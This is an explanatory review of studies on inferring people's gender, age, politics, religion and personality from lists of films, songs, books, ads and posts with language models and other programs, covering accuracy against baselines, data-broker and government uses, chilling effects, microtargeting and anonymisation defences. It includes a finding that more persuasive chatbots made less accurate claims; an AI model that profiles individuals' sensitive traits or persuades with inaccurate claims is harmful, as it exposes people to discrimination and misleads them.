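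Even prose sometimes reveals little about its writer. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), models guessed eight traits of people from their posts, but were more accurate than giving the same answer for everyone on only two, gender (69% against 54%) and ideology (35% against 31%). Guesses from lists of titles need the same comparison, particularly because the best-known film and music datasets come mostly from men, so always guessing "male" would usually be right.

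### Gender from films and music

Xin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs*, had a language model guess people's gender to make recommendations fairer. A recommender can pick up gender from behaviour and then treat men and women differently, for example by showing women fewer highly paid jobs. Engineers can train it to ignore gender, but usually only if they know the gender of some users, and many services never ask. The researchers used the language model's guesses in place of the missing labels.

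The researchers used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, without giving it any users labelled by gender. The model first generated several characters with different backgrounds. It then predicted each user's gender from a list of titles, once as each character, and the researchers took the majority answer. They applied this method to the same 6,040 MovieLens users as BlurMe, the earlier study of gender and film ratings, and to the listening histories of 53,295 users of the music site Last.fm.

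| | Films | Music |
|---|---|---|
| One character's guess | 71.9% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 71.5% |
| Calling everyone a man | 71.7% | about 74% |

The last row is not in the paper. Its MovieLens figure comes from the known number of men, and its Last.fm figure follows from the paper's results for random guessing. When a program labels people at random, its precision (the share of its "man" labels that are right) equals the share of men. On Last.fm, random guessing had a recall of about 50% and an F1 score of 0.594, which requires a precision of about 74%. *PerFairX* (2025) used a different Last.fm sample, in which 80% were men.

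The model's accuracy was less than five percentage points higher than the constant guess on films, and lower than the constant guess on music. Its F1 score for films was 0.84, the same score as calling everyone a man.

But both comparisons understate the model's performance. Always guessing "man" identifies no women, while the accuracy and F1 scores together imply that the majority vote correctly labelled about 59% of the women and 83% of the men in the film data. The label "woman" was therefore about 3.5 times as common among women as among men, which is as much evidence as three of quietharbor's books would provide if they were independent. For music the ratio was about 2.4. Because women were a minority, about 42% of the film users the model labelled women were men.

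BlurMe had reached 80.2% on the film data using star ratings and labelled users. Using only titles and general knowledge, Llama achieved a little over half of BlurMe's improvement over always guessing the same answer. Much of this knowledge consists of stereotypes. In one published explanation, the model listed Disney classics, romantic comedies and a lack of action films as signs that the user was a woman, but added that a man could have the same tastes.

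Later tests on the same films may be harder to trust, because the models may already have been trained on the test material. *ITDR* (2025), a collection of training exercises for language models, includes guessing MovieLens users' age, gender and occupation from the films they like.

The guesses did serve their original purpose, which was to help Xin and colleagues separate information about gender from the rest of what a recommender had learned about each user. They then trained another program to recover gender from what was left. For one type of film recommender, that program's AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.60, with almost no loss in the quality of recommendations. The drawback is that a service has to guess the gender of every user, including those who deliberately left it out.

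### Fifteen traits from public playlists

The researchers behind *From Beats to Breaches* tried a much wider range of traits, with a purpose-built network instead of a language model. Their data covered 739 Spotify users, who had answered questions about themselves and shared more than 10,000 playlists, an average of about 14 each. The best version of the network works in three steps:

1. It receives each playlist as 111 numbers, such as the average tempo, the range of release years and the popularity of the artists.
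2. It links any two playlists that share at least one song, whoever made them, and blends each playlist's numbers with those of the playlists linked to it.
3. It transforms the result for each of a user's playlists, adds these up and guesses the trait from the total.

Adding up a user's playlists allows for any number of them, in any order. The links let the network learn from other people with overlapping tastes, which a program that processes one playlist at a time can't do. However, the network's input doesn't include titles, so it can't distinguish a playlist of songs about divorce from any other with similar tempos, genres and artists.

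On nine of the 15 traits, this version beat all the simpler programs that read one playlist at a time, though sometimes barely. For alcohol use, its macro F1 was 0.59, against 0.58 for the best of them. It was clearly worse on some other traits, such as openness to new experience, where it scored 0.25 and an ordinary neural network scored 0.35. Its scores on the nine traits where it did best ranged from 0.18 for country to 0.60 for marital status.

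The paper compares these results with a "random classifier", which scored 0.40 for marital status, 0.27 for gender and 0.04 for country. Its scores were identical across test groups to two decimal places, so it was probably giving everyone the same answer, which sharply lowers macro F1. If the data recorded two genders, tossing a coin would score nearly 0.5, and the network's 0.50 for gender would be barely better than chance. For traits with many possible answers, such as country, even a low score can be well above chance.

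The paper lists political preference, sexual orientation and mental health among the things an attacker might want to know, but the data included none of them. The closest trait in the data was neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, which the network predicted with a score of 0.44.

### Decoy playlists

The same researchers designed a defence called JamShield. They first tried adding large random errors to the figures that Spotify calculates for each song, such as its danceability, and then tried removing those figures. Neither made much difference, because the genres, artists and dates remained.

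Adding decoy playlists worked better. JamShield takes other users' playlists and tests how much each one would mislead the network if added to the account. It then adds the most misleading ones and slightly adjusts their numbers to strengthen the effect. Spotify would have to do this itself, mixing the decoys with the real playlists whenever an outside program requested a user's collection.

| Trait | No decoys | One decoy | Four decoys |
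|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Alcohol use | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Sport | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Across the ten traits tested, one decoy lowered the score by an average of 0.10 and four decoys lowered it by 0.12, so most of the benefit came from the first.

These figures are probably optimistic, because JamShield was tested against the same network it was designed to mislead. A real profiler could use a different network, or train one on accounts that already contained decoys. JamShield also needs the user's true answer to steer the network away from it, so Spotify would need to know how much a user drinks before it could hide that information. The last step changes a playlist's numbers but not its songs, so it wouldn't mislead anyone who calculated the numbers from the songs themselves.

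### Personality and book preferences

For books, the closest large study is about personality. *Predicting Personality from Book Preferences with User-Generated Content Labels* (Ng, Bos and colleagues, 2017) used the same Facebook app as Kosinski and colleagues' study of Likes. It covered 61,662 people who had completed the app's personality questionnaire and had liked the Facebook page of at least one of 479 books. The questionnaire measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers gave each book the median score of its fans on each trait.

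The researchers described each book's content with the tags that Goodreads users had attached to it, merging about 24,000 tags into 396 groups. The strongest correlation (0.28) was between openness and the tag "back-burner", which readers use for books they have put aside for later. Light fantasy went with low openness (−0.26), books about relationships with extraversion (0.25), books about mental illness with neuroticism (0.25) and Christian classics with agreeableness (0.24).

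Combining all the tags gave much better predictions. One method explained 47% of the variation in openness, 37% in conscientiousness, 35% in extraversion, 31% in neuroticism and 24% in agreeableness. These figures describe differences between books, not readers, because taking the median of at least fifty fans removes most of the differences between individual fans.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that individual readers' openness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, while the typical scores of different books' fans have a standard deviation of only 3. Variation is measured in squares, so even perfect knowledge of a book's typical fan would explain 3²/10², or 9%, of the variation between readers. A program that predicts 47% of the differences between books would explain:

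0.47 × 9% ≈ 4%

A person's full list of books would reveal more than a single title, but the study did not test how much more. Its one result for individuals was that people who liked more books tended to be more open, with a correlation of 0.12, or about 1.4% of the variation in openness. The number of books liked was almost unrelated to the other four traits.

Some of the tags may also have predicted personality by revealing age or sex. Ng and colleagues point out that teenagers, who presumably like more books for teenagers, tend to be less conscientious than middle-aged people. The study also left out books with fewer than 50 likes, which excluded most obscure titles.

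No published study seems to have tested how accurately a language model can guess individual readers' traits from a bare list of their books, on Goodreads or any similar site. Developers already use models to make such guesses. In *Internalizing Multi-Agent Reasoning for Accurate and Efficient LLM-based Recommendation* (2026), a model infers Goodreads users' age, gender, education and spending power from their reading histories and reviews, as a step towards recommending books. The model is instructed to leave out whatever the evidence doesn't support, but this works only if it can detect when its evidence is weak.

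### Lists that companies make

Some lists contain items that a company's software recommended to a person. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, tested how much an outsider could learn from the 20 items a recommender suggests to each user. They ran a standard recommender on four datasets and trained programs to guess users' traits from its suggestions.

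Using only the lists, the researchers' best program guessed the gender of MovieLens users correctly 71.0% of the time, slightly less often than it would have by guessing that everyone was a man. Accuracy rose to 76.4% only when the researchers also used the wording of film titles and the viewing records of 90% of users, and knew the gender of 90% of them. Few outsiders would have all this information. The same method reached 64.8% accuracy for gender on a small Last.fm sample and 67.6% on a collection of news, videos and advertisements.

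Zhang and Liu also used data from Book-Crossing, a website where readers rate and share books. Their program put readers in the right one of seven age groups 18.0% of the time using the recommended books alone, and 23.9% of the time with all the extra data. Picking a group at random would be right 14.3% of the time, and always picking the largest group would be right more often than that. If that group contained a quarter of the readers, always picking it would be more accurate than every program in the study. This is the closest thing to a test on individual readers' books, and the results suggest that profiling readers this way would be difficult.

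Advertisements revealed more. Chen and colleagues studied 891 Australian Facebook users. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash describe each advertisement, guess the user's traits from each browsing session and then combine its notes from all the sessions. The table covers every trait except party preference. It compares the model's guesses with the most common answer among the volunteers, because the volunteers were so unlike the Australian population.

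| Trait | Gemini | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 76% | 64% |
| Age (7 groups) | 41% | 21% |
| Employment (3 groups) | 62% | 57% |
| Education (3 groups) | 44% | 42% |
| Income (12 groups) | 9% | 16% |

The model's age guesses were off by about one group on average, so it could usually tell a student from a pensioner. It was worse at income, where it would have picked the right bracket more often by putting everyone in the most common one. Its income guesses were off by 2.8 brackets on average, only slightly better than the 3.1 from always guessing the middle bracket.

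People were no better than OpenAI's GPT-5 at guessing traits from the advertisements. Six annotators looked at 100 single sessions and guessed gender correctly 74% of the time and employment 38% of the time, compared with 76% and 51% for GPT-5.

Advertisements may reveal age and gender so well because advertisers choose their audiences by those traits. Facebook's software also learns who responds to which ads. A list of the ads someone saw therefore reflects some of what Facebook already knew or had guessed about them, unlike a shelf that quietharbor filled by hand.

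### The results side by side

| Input | Trait | Method | Sample | Score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films watched | Gender | Llama 3 8B | 6,040 people | 76.4% | 71.7% |
| Music played | Gender | Llama 3 8B | 53,295 people | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Public playlists | Marital status | Trained network | 739 people | F1 0.60 | F1 0.40 |
| Public playlists | Age | Trained network | 739 people | F1 0.38 | F1 0.06 |
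| Public playlists | Country | Trained network | 739 people | F1 0.18 | F1 0.04 |
| Tags of liked books | Openness | Trained program | 479 books | 47% of variation between books | 0% |
| Recommended films | Gender | Trained network | 6,040 people | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| Recommended books | Age | Trained network | Book-Crossing users | 18.0% | 14.3% (random) |
| Advertisements | Gender | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 872 people | 76% | 64% |
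| Advertisements | Income | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 783 people | 9% | 16% |

"Chance level" means the constant guess unless the table lists a different baseline. For playlists, it means the paper's "random classifier", which is probably also a constant guess.

Lists reveal gender and approximate age best, but only enough to make guesses better than chance. No list in the table would let a stranger be confident about one person's gender. Lists reveal marital status, drinking, employment and personality weakly, and education hardly at all. The advertisements did not reveal income, although playlists gave a weak indication of people's economic situation. Lists and prose seem to differ most in revealing country, which a model could usually identify from chatbot conversations but the playlist network usually could not.

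None of these studies tested whether lists reveal religion or health, though earlier work had distinguished Christians from Muslims fairly well using their Facebook Likes, which are also a kind of list.

Newer models would probably score higher than Llama 3 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. How much higher depends on how much the titles reveal about the trait. For gender and films, BlurMe's 80.2% gives a rough idea, because that program learned from thousands of labelled users which films men and women watch. Nobody seems to have published even a rough figure for a shelf like quietharbor's.

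## Guessing politics and religion: accuracy and harm

Researchers have tested politics more thoroughly than any other sensitive trait, though mostly using what people write rather than what they read or watch. Lee and colleagues gave two language models text that about 5,500 people had posted on Debate.org and Reddit, and asked whether each person was closer to the Republican or the Democratic Party. Researchers have paid much less attention to guessing religion, although what people say about religion is one of the best clues to their party.

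### A test on debates and comments

On Debate.org, pairs of users argued for and against a proposition, and the user who opened the debate filed it under one of 23 topics. The study covered 1,776 users who called themselves Republicans and 1,735 who called themselves Democrats. The researchers combined each user's arguments in a debate into one text and classified every debate outside the "Politics" topic as general.

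Reddit users don't state a party, so the researchers started with people who had commented on popular posts in r/Conservative and r/democrats. They dropped those whose comments had a negative average score and drew 1,000 at random from each forum. They then collected up to 100 of each person's latest comments elsewhere on Reddit and joined the comments from each forum into one text.

To check the Reddit labels, five of the researchers read 50 comments from the two partisan forums and guessed each commenter's side. Their majority guess matched the forum for 92% of the comments. This confirms that well-liked comments in r/Conservative sound conservative, but it doesn't show how the commenters vote.

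The two models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers trained neither on labelled users. For each text, the model named a party and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the guesses about each person in three ways. For example, the model might label five of a user's texts "Democrat" with a confidence of 1 and the other two "Republican" with a confidence of 4. A majority vote labels this user a Democrat. Weighting each guess by its confidence gives 8 to 5 for Republican. The third method counts only the texts with the highest confidence, here the two Republican ones, and it usually worked best.

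The table shows GPT-4o's macro F1 scores, for which chance is about 0.5.

| Text | Single text | Whole person, most confident texts only |
|---|---|---|
| Debate.org, general | 0.619 | 0.685 |
| Debate.org, politics | 0.711 | 0.750 |
| Reddit, general | 0.606 | 0.799 |
| Reddit, politics | 0.776 | 0.829 |

Llama was weaker. On single Reddit texts of all kinds it scored 0.534, hardly better than a coin toss, while GPT-4o scored 0.624.

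Ignoring most of the texts raised the score from 0.606 to 0.799. On general Reddit text, the prediction for each person used an average of 2.4 texts out of 21. Most of what these people wrote about other subjects gave no useful hint of their politics, but GPT-4o could roughly identify the texts that did. Its least confident guesses were about as good as chance, while its most confident ones scored above 0.8, which is evidence that the model's stated confidence is informative.

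With two groups of equal size, a score of 0.799 means about four guesses in five were right. But everyone in the test was on one side or the other, and the Reddit users were committed enough to comment in a partisan forum. If 400 of 1,000 people supported neither party, a model that had to name one would be wrong about all 400. If it were right about 80% of the other 600, only 48% of its labels would be correct.

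### Trained programs on the same task

Lee and colleagues also trained conventional programs on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. On general Reddit text, the best of these scored 0.619 for whole users. GPT-4o scored 0.642 on the same test data with a majority vote and 0.693 when the researchers weighted its guesses by confidence. On general Debate.org text, the corresponding figures were 0.599, 0.632 and 0.650.

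With the same voting rule, the language model was only slightly ahead, and much of its lead came from the confidence ratings. The researchers did not let the trained programs use confidence because, they said, such programs don't generate it. But logistic regression, one of the methods they used, gives a probability for every text, which could have served as a confidence rating. The language model's lead over a well-built conventional program may therefore be smaller than the study suggests.

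GPT-4o's score of 0.693 is also well below its 0.799 in the main test, probably because the researchers split the data by text rather than by person, so each test included only about a fifth of a person's writing. If so, the conventional programs had an advantage, because they had trained on other texts by the same users.

Even so, GPT-4o came close to the best of the conventional programs, or beat it, without any labelled users.

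### How political the "non-political" text was

The 0.799 figure is for text that the study classed as non-political, but the classification was loose. GPT-4o sorted Reddit's forums into topics based on their descriptions. It put r/FOXNEWS under News, r/MarchAgainstNazis under Society, and r/AskLibertarians under Philosophy, so comments in all three counted as non-political.

In a stricter test, the researchers trained a program on half of the users to recognise political texts, then used it to remove such texts from the other half's general conversation. GPT-4o then scored 0.722 on general Reddit text, and Llama scored 0.745. The program tended to remove the texts about which the models were most confident, which suggests that some of the original accuracy came from political texts that had been classed as general conversation.

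Even 0.722 may be too high for conversation with no politics in it, because the program used to filter out political texts was poor at recognising them on Reddit, with a macro F1 of 0.673. It did better on Debate.org, at 0.800, and filtering made little difference there. GPT-4o scored 0.670 after filtering, compared with 0.685 for all users before. Some signal therefore remains after most of the obvious politics is removed, but it supports only a tentative guess about a person.

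### Religion is a strong clue, films a weak one

The models' success at guessing people's politics varied greatly by topic. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 using people's arguments about religion, almost as high as with arguments about politics itself. It scored 0.698 on science and 0.687 on health, but much lower on sport, music, fashion and films. The ranking of topics was similar for both models and on both websites, although scores for entertainment were somewhat higher on Reddit, perhaps because its comments are newer and more lifestyle choices have since become political.

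A topic tended to reveal more if people discussed it in language similar to political debate, or if many of the same people also debated politics. In the United States, religion and conservatism share some vocabulary. *Inferring Human Traits From Facebook Statuses* (2018) found that "church" was the word that best distinguished religious Facebook users from non-religious ones, and also conservatives from liberals.

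Lee and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's confidence was low for texts containing single words such as "space" or "car", and much higher for texts containing "Tesla", "boomer" or "Taylor Swift". Some of the most useful words were equally common among Republicans and Democrats. Both wrote about the minimum wage, for example, and the model presumably used what they said about it.

This makes it hard to infer quietharbor's politics from their shelf. A list of titles shows which subjects interest someone but not what they think about them. A reader may own a history of the Catholic Church because they are devout, because they have left the Church, or because they teach the Reformation. The same person would probably make the reason clear in a debate about religion.

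### Political books and the people who buy them

Openly political books are an exception, because the title often contains the opinion. Shi and colleagues used a map of partisan books to build their scores for scientific fields, which gave some support to the visitor's hunch about quietharbor. Two people independently classified 3,530 politically relevant titles on Amazon, with a third to break ties. They classed 673 as conservative and 583 as liberal, and set aside the other 2,274 as unclear. In Amazon's lists of books bought by the same customers, 97.2% of the conservative books linked to other conservative books, and 93.7% of the liberal ones to other liberal books.

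The links were consistent enough to replace the human readers. When the researchers ignored the hand-made labels and classified each book by the books it was linked to, the two methods agreed for more than 96% of the books. One exception was *Rules for Radicals*, by the left-wing community organiser Saul Alinsky, which sold alongside conservative books because activists in the Tea Party, a conservative movement, admired his tactics. A language model that knew only Alinsky's reputation would have misjudged those buyers' politics.

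Buyers of liberal books preferred scientific fields driven by curiosity, such as zoology, while buyers of conservative books preferred applied ones, such as organic chemistry. Even within one field, buyers of conservative books chose a narrower set of titles, further from the field's most connected books.

Like the scores for scientific fields, these figures describe books, not the people who buy them, and Amazon lists only books that sell together unusually often. The lists also depend on the shop. Only 9% of the links on Amazon also appeared at Barnes & Noble, another large American bookseller, although a book's number of links to political titles was fairly similar at both (a correlation of 0.60). The study is good evidence that a shelf with three conservative bestsellers probably belongs to a conservative. Quietharbor's shelf has no political books, so a visitor would have to guess from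 the books on wolves and black holes, which are much more weakly linked to politics.

### Old models and missing tests

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B both came out in 2024. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable and would probably understand a sarcastic comment or an obscure reference better. We don't know how much better they would guess someone's political party, because newer profiling research has mostly tested other things. For example, *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) still used GPT-4o, and the eight traits it tested did not include politics or religion.

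Two newer papers show that language models associate tastes with beliefs. For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), researchers wrote two answers to each of 100 questions about music, one in a style they considered left-wing and one in a style they considered right-wing. Language models that judged the unlabeled answers often rated them neutral, but when they chose a side, they agreed with the researchers 91% of the time. A different model, which the researchers trained on the right-wing answers, then gave right-wing, authoritarian answers to a political questionnaire. This is striking evidence that models have learned a link between music and politics from their training text, but the study did not test whether the link holds for actual listeners.

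*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) tested whether models could predict if a real person would agree with a proposition, given their demographic details and some of their other beliefs. Scores were about 50 out of 100 without any information about the person. With both kinds of information, they rose to 58.5 on political propositions and 65.7 on religious ones, but only 51.1 on those about entertainment. Because associations work in both directions, people's opinions about entertainment probably reveal little about their background and other beliefs, unless the models missed a link.

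### Religion as the trait to guess

Few studies have directly tested whether a language model can guess someone's religion, and none seems to have used a public list of books, films or songs. The closest test is in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. 212 people in India donated their ChatGPT conversations, Google searches and YouTube histories, and reported their religion and their vote in the 2024 general election. A version of Llama then guessed both from each history. The guesses are scored by F1, weighted by the size of each group.

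| History | Religion | Vote (three options) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT conversations | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Google searches | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| YouTube searches | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| YouTube videos watched | 0.72 | 0.29 |

The religion scores look high, but the paper doesn't report what a constant guess would achieve. *Bridging or Breaking* (2024), a study of religious polarisation on Twitter, gives India's population as about 80% Hindu and 14% Muslim. If the volunteers had the same mix, a program that called everyone a Hindu would have a precision of 80% and a recall of 100% for Hindus, which is an F1 of 0.89. It would score zero for everyone else. Weighted by group size, its overall score would be:

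0.80 × 0.89 ≈ 0.71

A constant guess for religion scored as well as the model did from ChatGPT conversations. Only YouTube searches gave the model a clearly better score, and many of those were for prayers, rituals and translations of scripture, which come close to stating a religion. Viewing history, the source most like a list of tastes, was barely better than the constant guess for religion and was the worst of the four sources for guessing the vote.

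*U.S. Religious Landscape on Twitter* (2014), an older study, used more direct clues. It trained programs to identify religious users and found that the accounts people followed were a more reliable guide than their tweets. For example, following a pastor and two Christian charities strongly suggests that someone is Christian.

In some countries, a person's name may reveal their religion more reliably than their reading does. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2020), in *It's All in the Name*, trained programs to infer religion from the patterns of letters in South Asian names. The programs were highly accurate, even on names they had not seen before, and adding the name of a parent or spouse made them more accurate. *Bridging or Breaking* used such a program to label 692,559 Twitter users as Muslim or non-Muslim. Someone who hides their reading but posts under their own name may therefore still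 reveal their religion.

### Brokers, governments and employers

Companies were selling guesses about people's religion and politics well before language models could make them. The best-documented recent case is Mobilewalla, an American data broker (a company that trades in information about people it has no dealings with). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, set out its allegations in the *Mobilewalla Complaint* in January 2025.

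According to the complaint, Mobilewalla bought or collected location data from phones, and kept data from advertising auctions it had not won. Between January 2018 and June 2020, it collected more than two billion advertising identifiers, the codes that let advertisers recognise a phone. It inferred people's characteristics from where their phones had been, and offered clients lists of phones grouped by characteristic. One client's list targeted Hispanic churchgoers. The company also drew virtual boundaries around political rallies and protests to identify who attended, and often traced phones it found at polling places and state capitols to their owners' homes. It advertised that it could tell whether someone had been to a political rally in the past five years.

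Some of the uses were unrelated to advertising. The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla experimented with tracking where union organisers travelled, and passed phone data to others for government purposes. According to MediaPost's *FTC Restricts Mobilewalla From Collecting RTB Location Data*, the company's chief executive told the US Senate that some of its location data had reached law enforcement agencies through another broker. The FTC later approved an order banning the company from using or selling data about visits to religious organisations, political gatherings and other sensitive places. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson agreed that the company had collected auction data unfairly, but did not agree that grouping people by characteristic was unlawful in itself.

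Location data is much stronger evidence than taste. Someone whose phone is in a church every Sunday morning is probably a churchgoer, but anybody might have a popular book on the Gospels on their shelf. There seems to be no documented case of a broker selling religious or political labels that a language model derived from ratings or reading lists. But the Mobilewalla case shows that such labels have buyers and that some brokers set no limits on which traits they will sell, so a market would already exist if public shelves became a cheap source.

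Governments have also used social media to look for people's opinions. In March 2025, the news site Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to review foreign students' social media accounts and revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. In June 2025, the department told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their social media profiles public so that officials could vet them. Officials were mainly looking for views people had disclosed in their own words, but deciding whether a post "appears" to support a group requires interpretation. A public profile also shows what its owner likes, follows and reads, and officials could use the same software to examine that activity without changing the rules for applicants.

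Employers also look at candidates' online profiles. Acquisti and Fong (2020), in *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks*, created social media profiles for invented job candidates and applied to more than 4,000 American employers. The applications were the same, but one candidate's profile showed that he was Muslim and another's that he was Christian. The Muslim candidate received 13% fewer interview invitations nationally, a difference that was not statistically significant, but employers in Republican areas showed a significant bias against him. The profiles stated the candidates' religion, but employers who discriminate on that basis might also act on an inferred religion, particularly if it appeared in a background report.

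Private groups can do harm with a single correct match. The FTC's complaint describes a group that used phone location data to name a Catholic priest who had visited places associated with gay people, and he had to resign. The evidence was again location data, but the case shows that accuracy across a population matters little to someone with one target. A group that wants to expose clergy needs only a few good leads, which it can check by other means before publishing.

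### When the guess is wrong

People who discriminate act on what they believe about someone, so a mistaken belief does as much damage as a correct one. Mobilewalla published a report on the people who protested after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020. It inferred their race partly from the places of worship where their phones had been. In an email that the FTC quotes, an employee explained that "Hindu temples indicate you are highly likely to be Hindu/Indian", a rule that would also have counted someone who went to a temple for a friend's wedding.

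Even people who find out about such a mistake may struggle to correct it. Quietharbor has no document that rules out being a Democrat, as a birth certificate would settle their date of birth, and they may not want to disclose their actual politics. Someone wrongly taken for a member of a persecuted minority has to deny belonging to it, which lends legitimacy to a question the persecutor shouldn't be asking.

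Mistakes also affect some groups more than others. The study of Indian volunteers was part of a larger one covering four countries, in which the model took half of the women for men, often because they had asked about technical subjects. The researchers concluded that people who fit the model's stereotypes lose their privacy, while those who don't are given a false identity. Religious stereotypes could work the same way. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), four models wrote descriptions of people. All four tended to make older generations Christian and younger ones unaffiliated, and prompts with Black names produced the highest proportion of Muslims. If models use the same associations when guessing religion, one service after another would misread a devout 20-year-old as unaffiliated, and comparing several models' answers would not reveal the mistake.

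When a model guesses who belongs to a small religious group, its false alarms can outnumber its correct guesses. A government that questions everyone the model flags could therefore spend most of its effort on people who don't belong to the group. It might accept these errors because they mainly harm the people questioned.

### Readers who think someone is watching

People may change what they read if they expect others to draw conclusions from it, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The FTC listed this effect among the injuries in the Mobilewalla case, where it alleged that selling location data discouraged people from exercising their rights to free speech and worship.

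Self-censorship in reading is difficult to measure because nobody records the books that people decide not to open. The best-known evidence comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013, newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use*, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped immediately afterwards, and that a previous upward trend in views reversed. Reading an encyclopedia article about al-Qaeda is legal, and most readers presumably had ordinary reasons for doing so.

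Inference could have a broader effect than that kind of surveillance. A reader worried about an official list of suspicious topics can avoid those topics, but one worried about a language model doesn't know which titles count against them. Even a book on wolves might, so the only safe course is to avoid anything unusual or stop listing books at all. This can happen even if the model is inaccurate or doesn't exist, as long as people believe someone is using one.

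Unlike Wikipedia's readers, who feared that the authorities could see them reading, quietharbor can read anything and leave it off the shelf. People are therefore more likely to hold back public recommendations and frank reviews than to stop reading, particularly when the books are about religion, sexuality or illness. Reviews of these books help other readers most when the reviewer has personal experience. No study seems to have measured whether fear of language models has discouraged people from posting them.

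### Does tailoring a message make it more persuasive?

Lee and colleagues warn that guesses about people's politics could enable political microtargeting, the practice of sending voters different messages according to their traits. Microtargeting can manipulate people as critics fear only if the guesses are reasonably accurate and a message tailored to someone's traits persuades them more than a good message written for everybody. The evidence that tailored messages are more persuasive is weaker than most people assume.

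Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*, tested whether tailoring political messages to individuals made them more persuasive. The study had 8,587 participants, who gave their demographic details and political views. Some read a message on a political issue that GPT-4 had tailored to them using these answers, while others read one it had written without any information about them. Both kinds changed opinions, the general messages by an average of 6.2 percentage points and the tailored ones by 4.8, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Tailoring had no detectable benefit even though GPT-4 had people's own answers, and a campaign that relied on guesses would have worse information.

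A single message gives a model little room to adapt, so a conversation might be a fairer test of personalisation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations between nearly 77,000 British participants and 19 language models on 707 political issues. Personalisation increased persuasion by less than one percentage point. Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims, and the more persuasive models tended to make less accurate claims. These results suggest that false information is a bigger concern than personal profiles when chatbots are used to manipulate people.

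Other experiments have found larger effects. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, gender, politics and a few similar facts, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Without those facts, it was not significantly more persuasive than they were. This suggests that personal information helped, but comparing each version with humans only indirectly compares the two versions, and the study was far smaller than Hackenburg and Tappin's.

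Campaigns can also use a trait to choose between existing messages. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, found that matching messages to voters by a trait could beat the alternatives by 70% or more, though mainly on one of the two issues they tested. Using more than one trait didn't help further. If this holds generally, a campaign that knows or can guess a voter's party can already get most of the benefit, and a profile built from sixty books would add little.

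These results bear on the best-known case of political profiling, that of Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The firm had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never agreed to share it, and boasted that it could predict voters' personalities and use those predictions to influence them. When the UK's Information Commissioner's Office closed its investigation in 2020, it reported that the firm's methods were mostly standard and that some of the firm's staff had worried about their leaders' exaggerated claims. Experiments since then make it unlikely that personality profiles gave the firm much power over voters, though this does not excuse how it got the data.

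A campaign can still benefit from guessing people's politics even if it persuades no one. It can ask likely supporters for money, remind them to vote, and leave everyone else alone. A guess that is right four times in five is good enough for this, and the people it gets wrong lose little more than the time spent deleting an email. If a hostile government or employer used the same list, those same people could lose a visa or a job.

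## Whether users, platforms or model makers can block the inference

To guess quietharbor's politics, a visitor needs a list of books, a website that displays it and a model that can interpret it. Quietharbor could change the list, the website could hide it, and the company behind the model could forbid the question. Researchers disagree about how much these defences would achieve. Yan and colleagues believe their defence can prevent the guess itself. Lermen and colleagues think attacks have become so much cheaper than defences that people may have to reconsider what they can treat as private online.

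### Why removing names and places fails

Commercial tools for anonymising text, such as Microsoft's Azure Language Service, mask details such as names, addresses and places. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what these tools miss, a comment in which someone says they walked over to see the "left shark thing" live after their final exams. The phrase refers to the halftime show at the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the comment reveals where the writer lived without naming any place.

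Removing only some of the clues may also fail to hide a trait. If a person writes that they were nine when the first iPhone came out and are 25 now, either fact is enough to reveal their age. A tool that deleted one of them would get half credit under older tests. Staab and colleagues instead judge a defence by whether a strong language model can still guess the trait.

### Guessing and rewriting in turn

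They also use that guess to improve the text, in a repeating cycle:

1. One model reads the text and guesses the writer's traits, with its reasons.
2. A second model rewrites the passages that gave the traits away, for example by changing "my husband" to "my partner".
3. The first model tries again on the new version, and the cycle continues until it can no longer guess or a set number of rounds is over.

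The researchers tested this on 426 of the shorter profiles from their earlier Reddit study, using GPT-4 in both roles and as the final judge. Fifty people separately rated how well synthetic comments kept their meaning after being rewritten.

| Version | Traits GPT-4 guessed correctly | Meaning kept (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% | – |
| Azure masking | 66.3% | 0.47 |
| Three rounds of rewriting | 45.3% | 0.67 |
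| Five rounds of rewriting | 41.6% | not rated |

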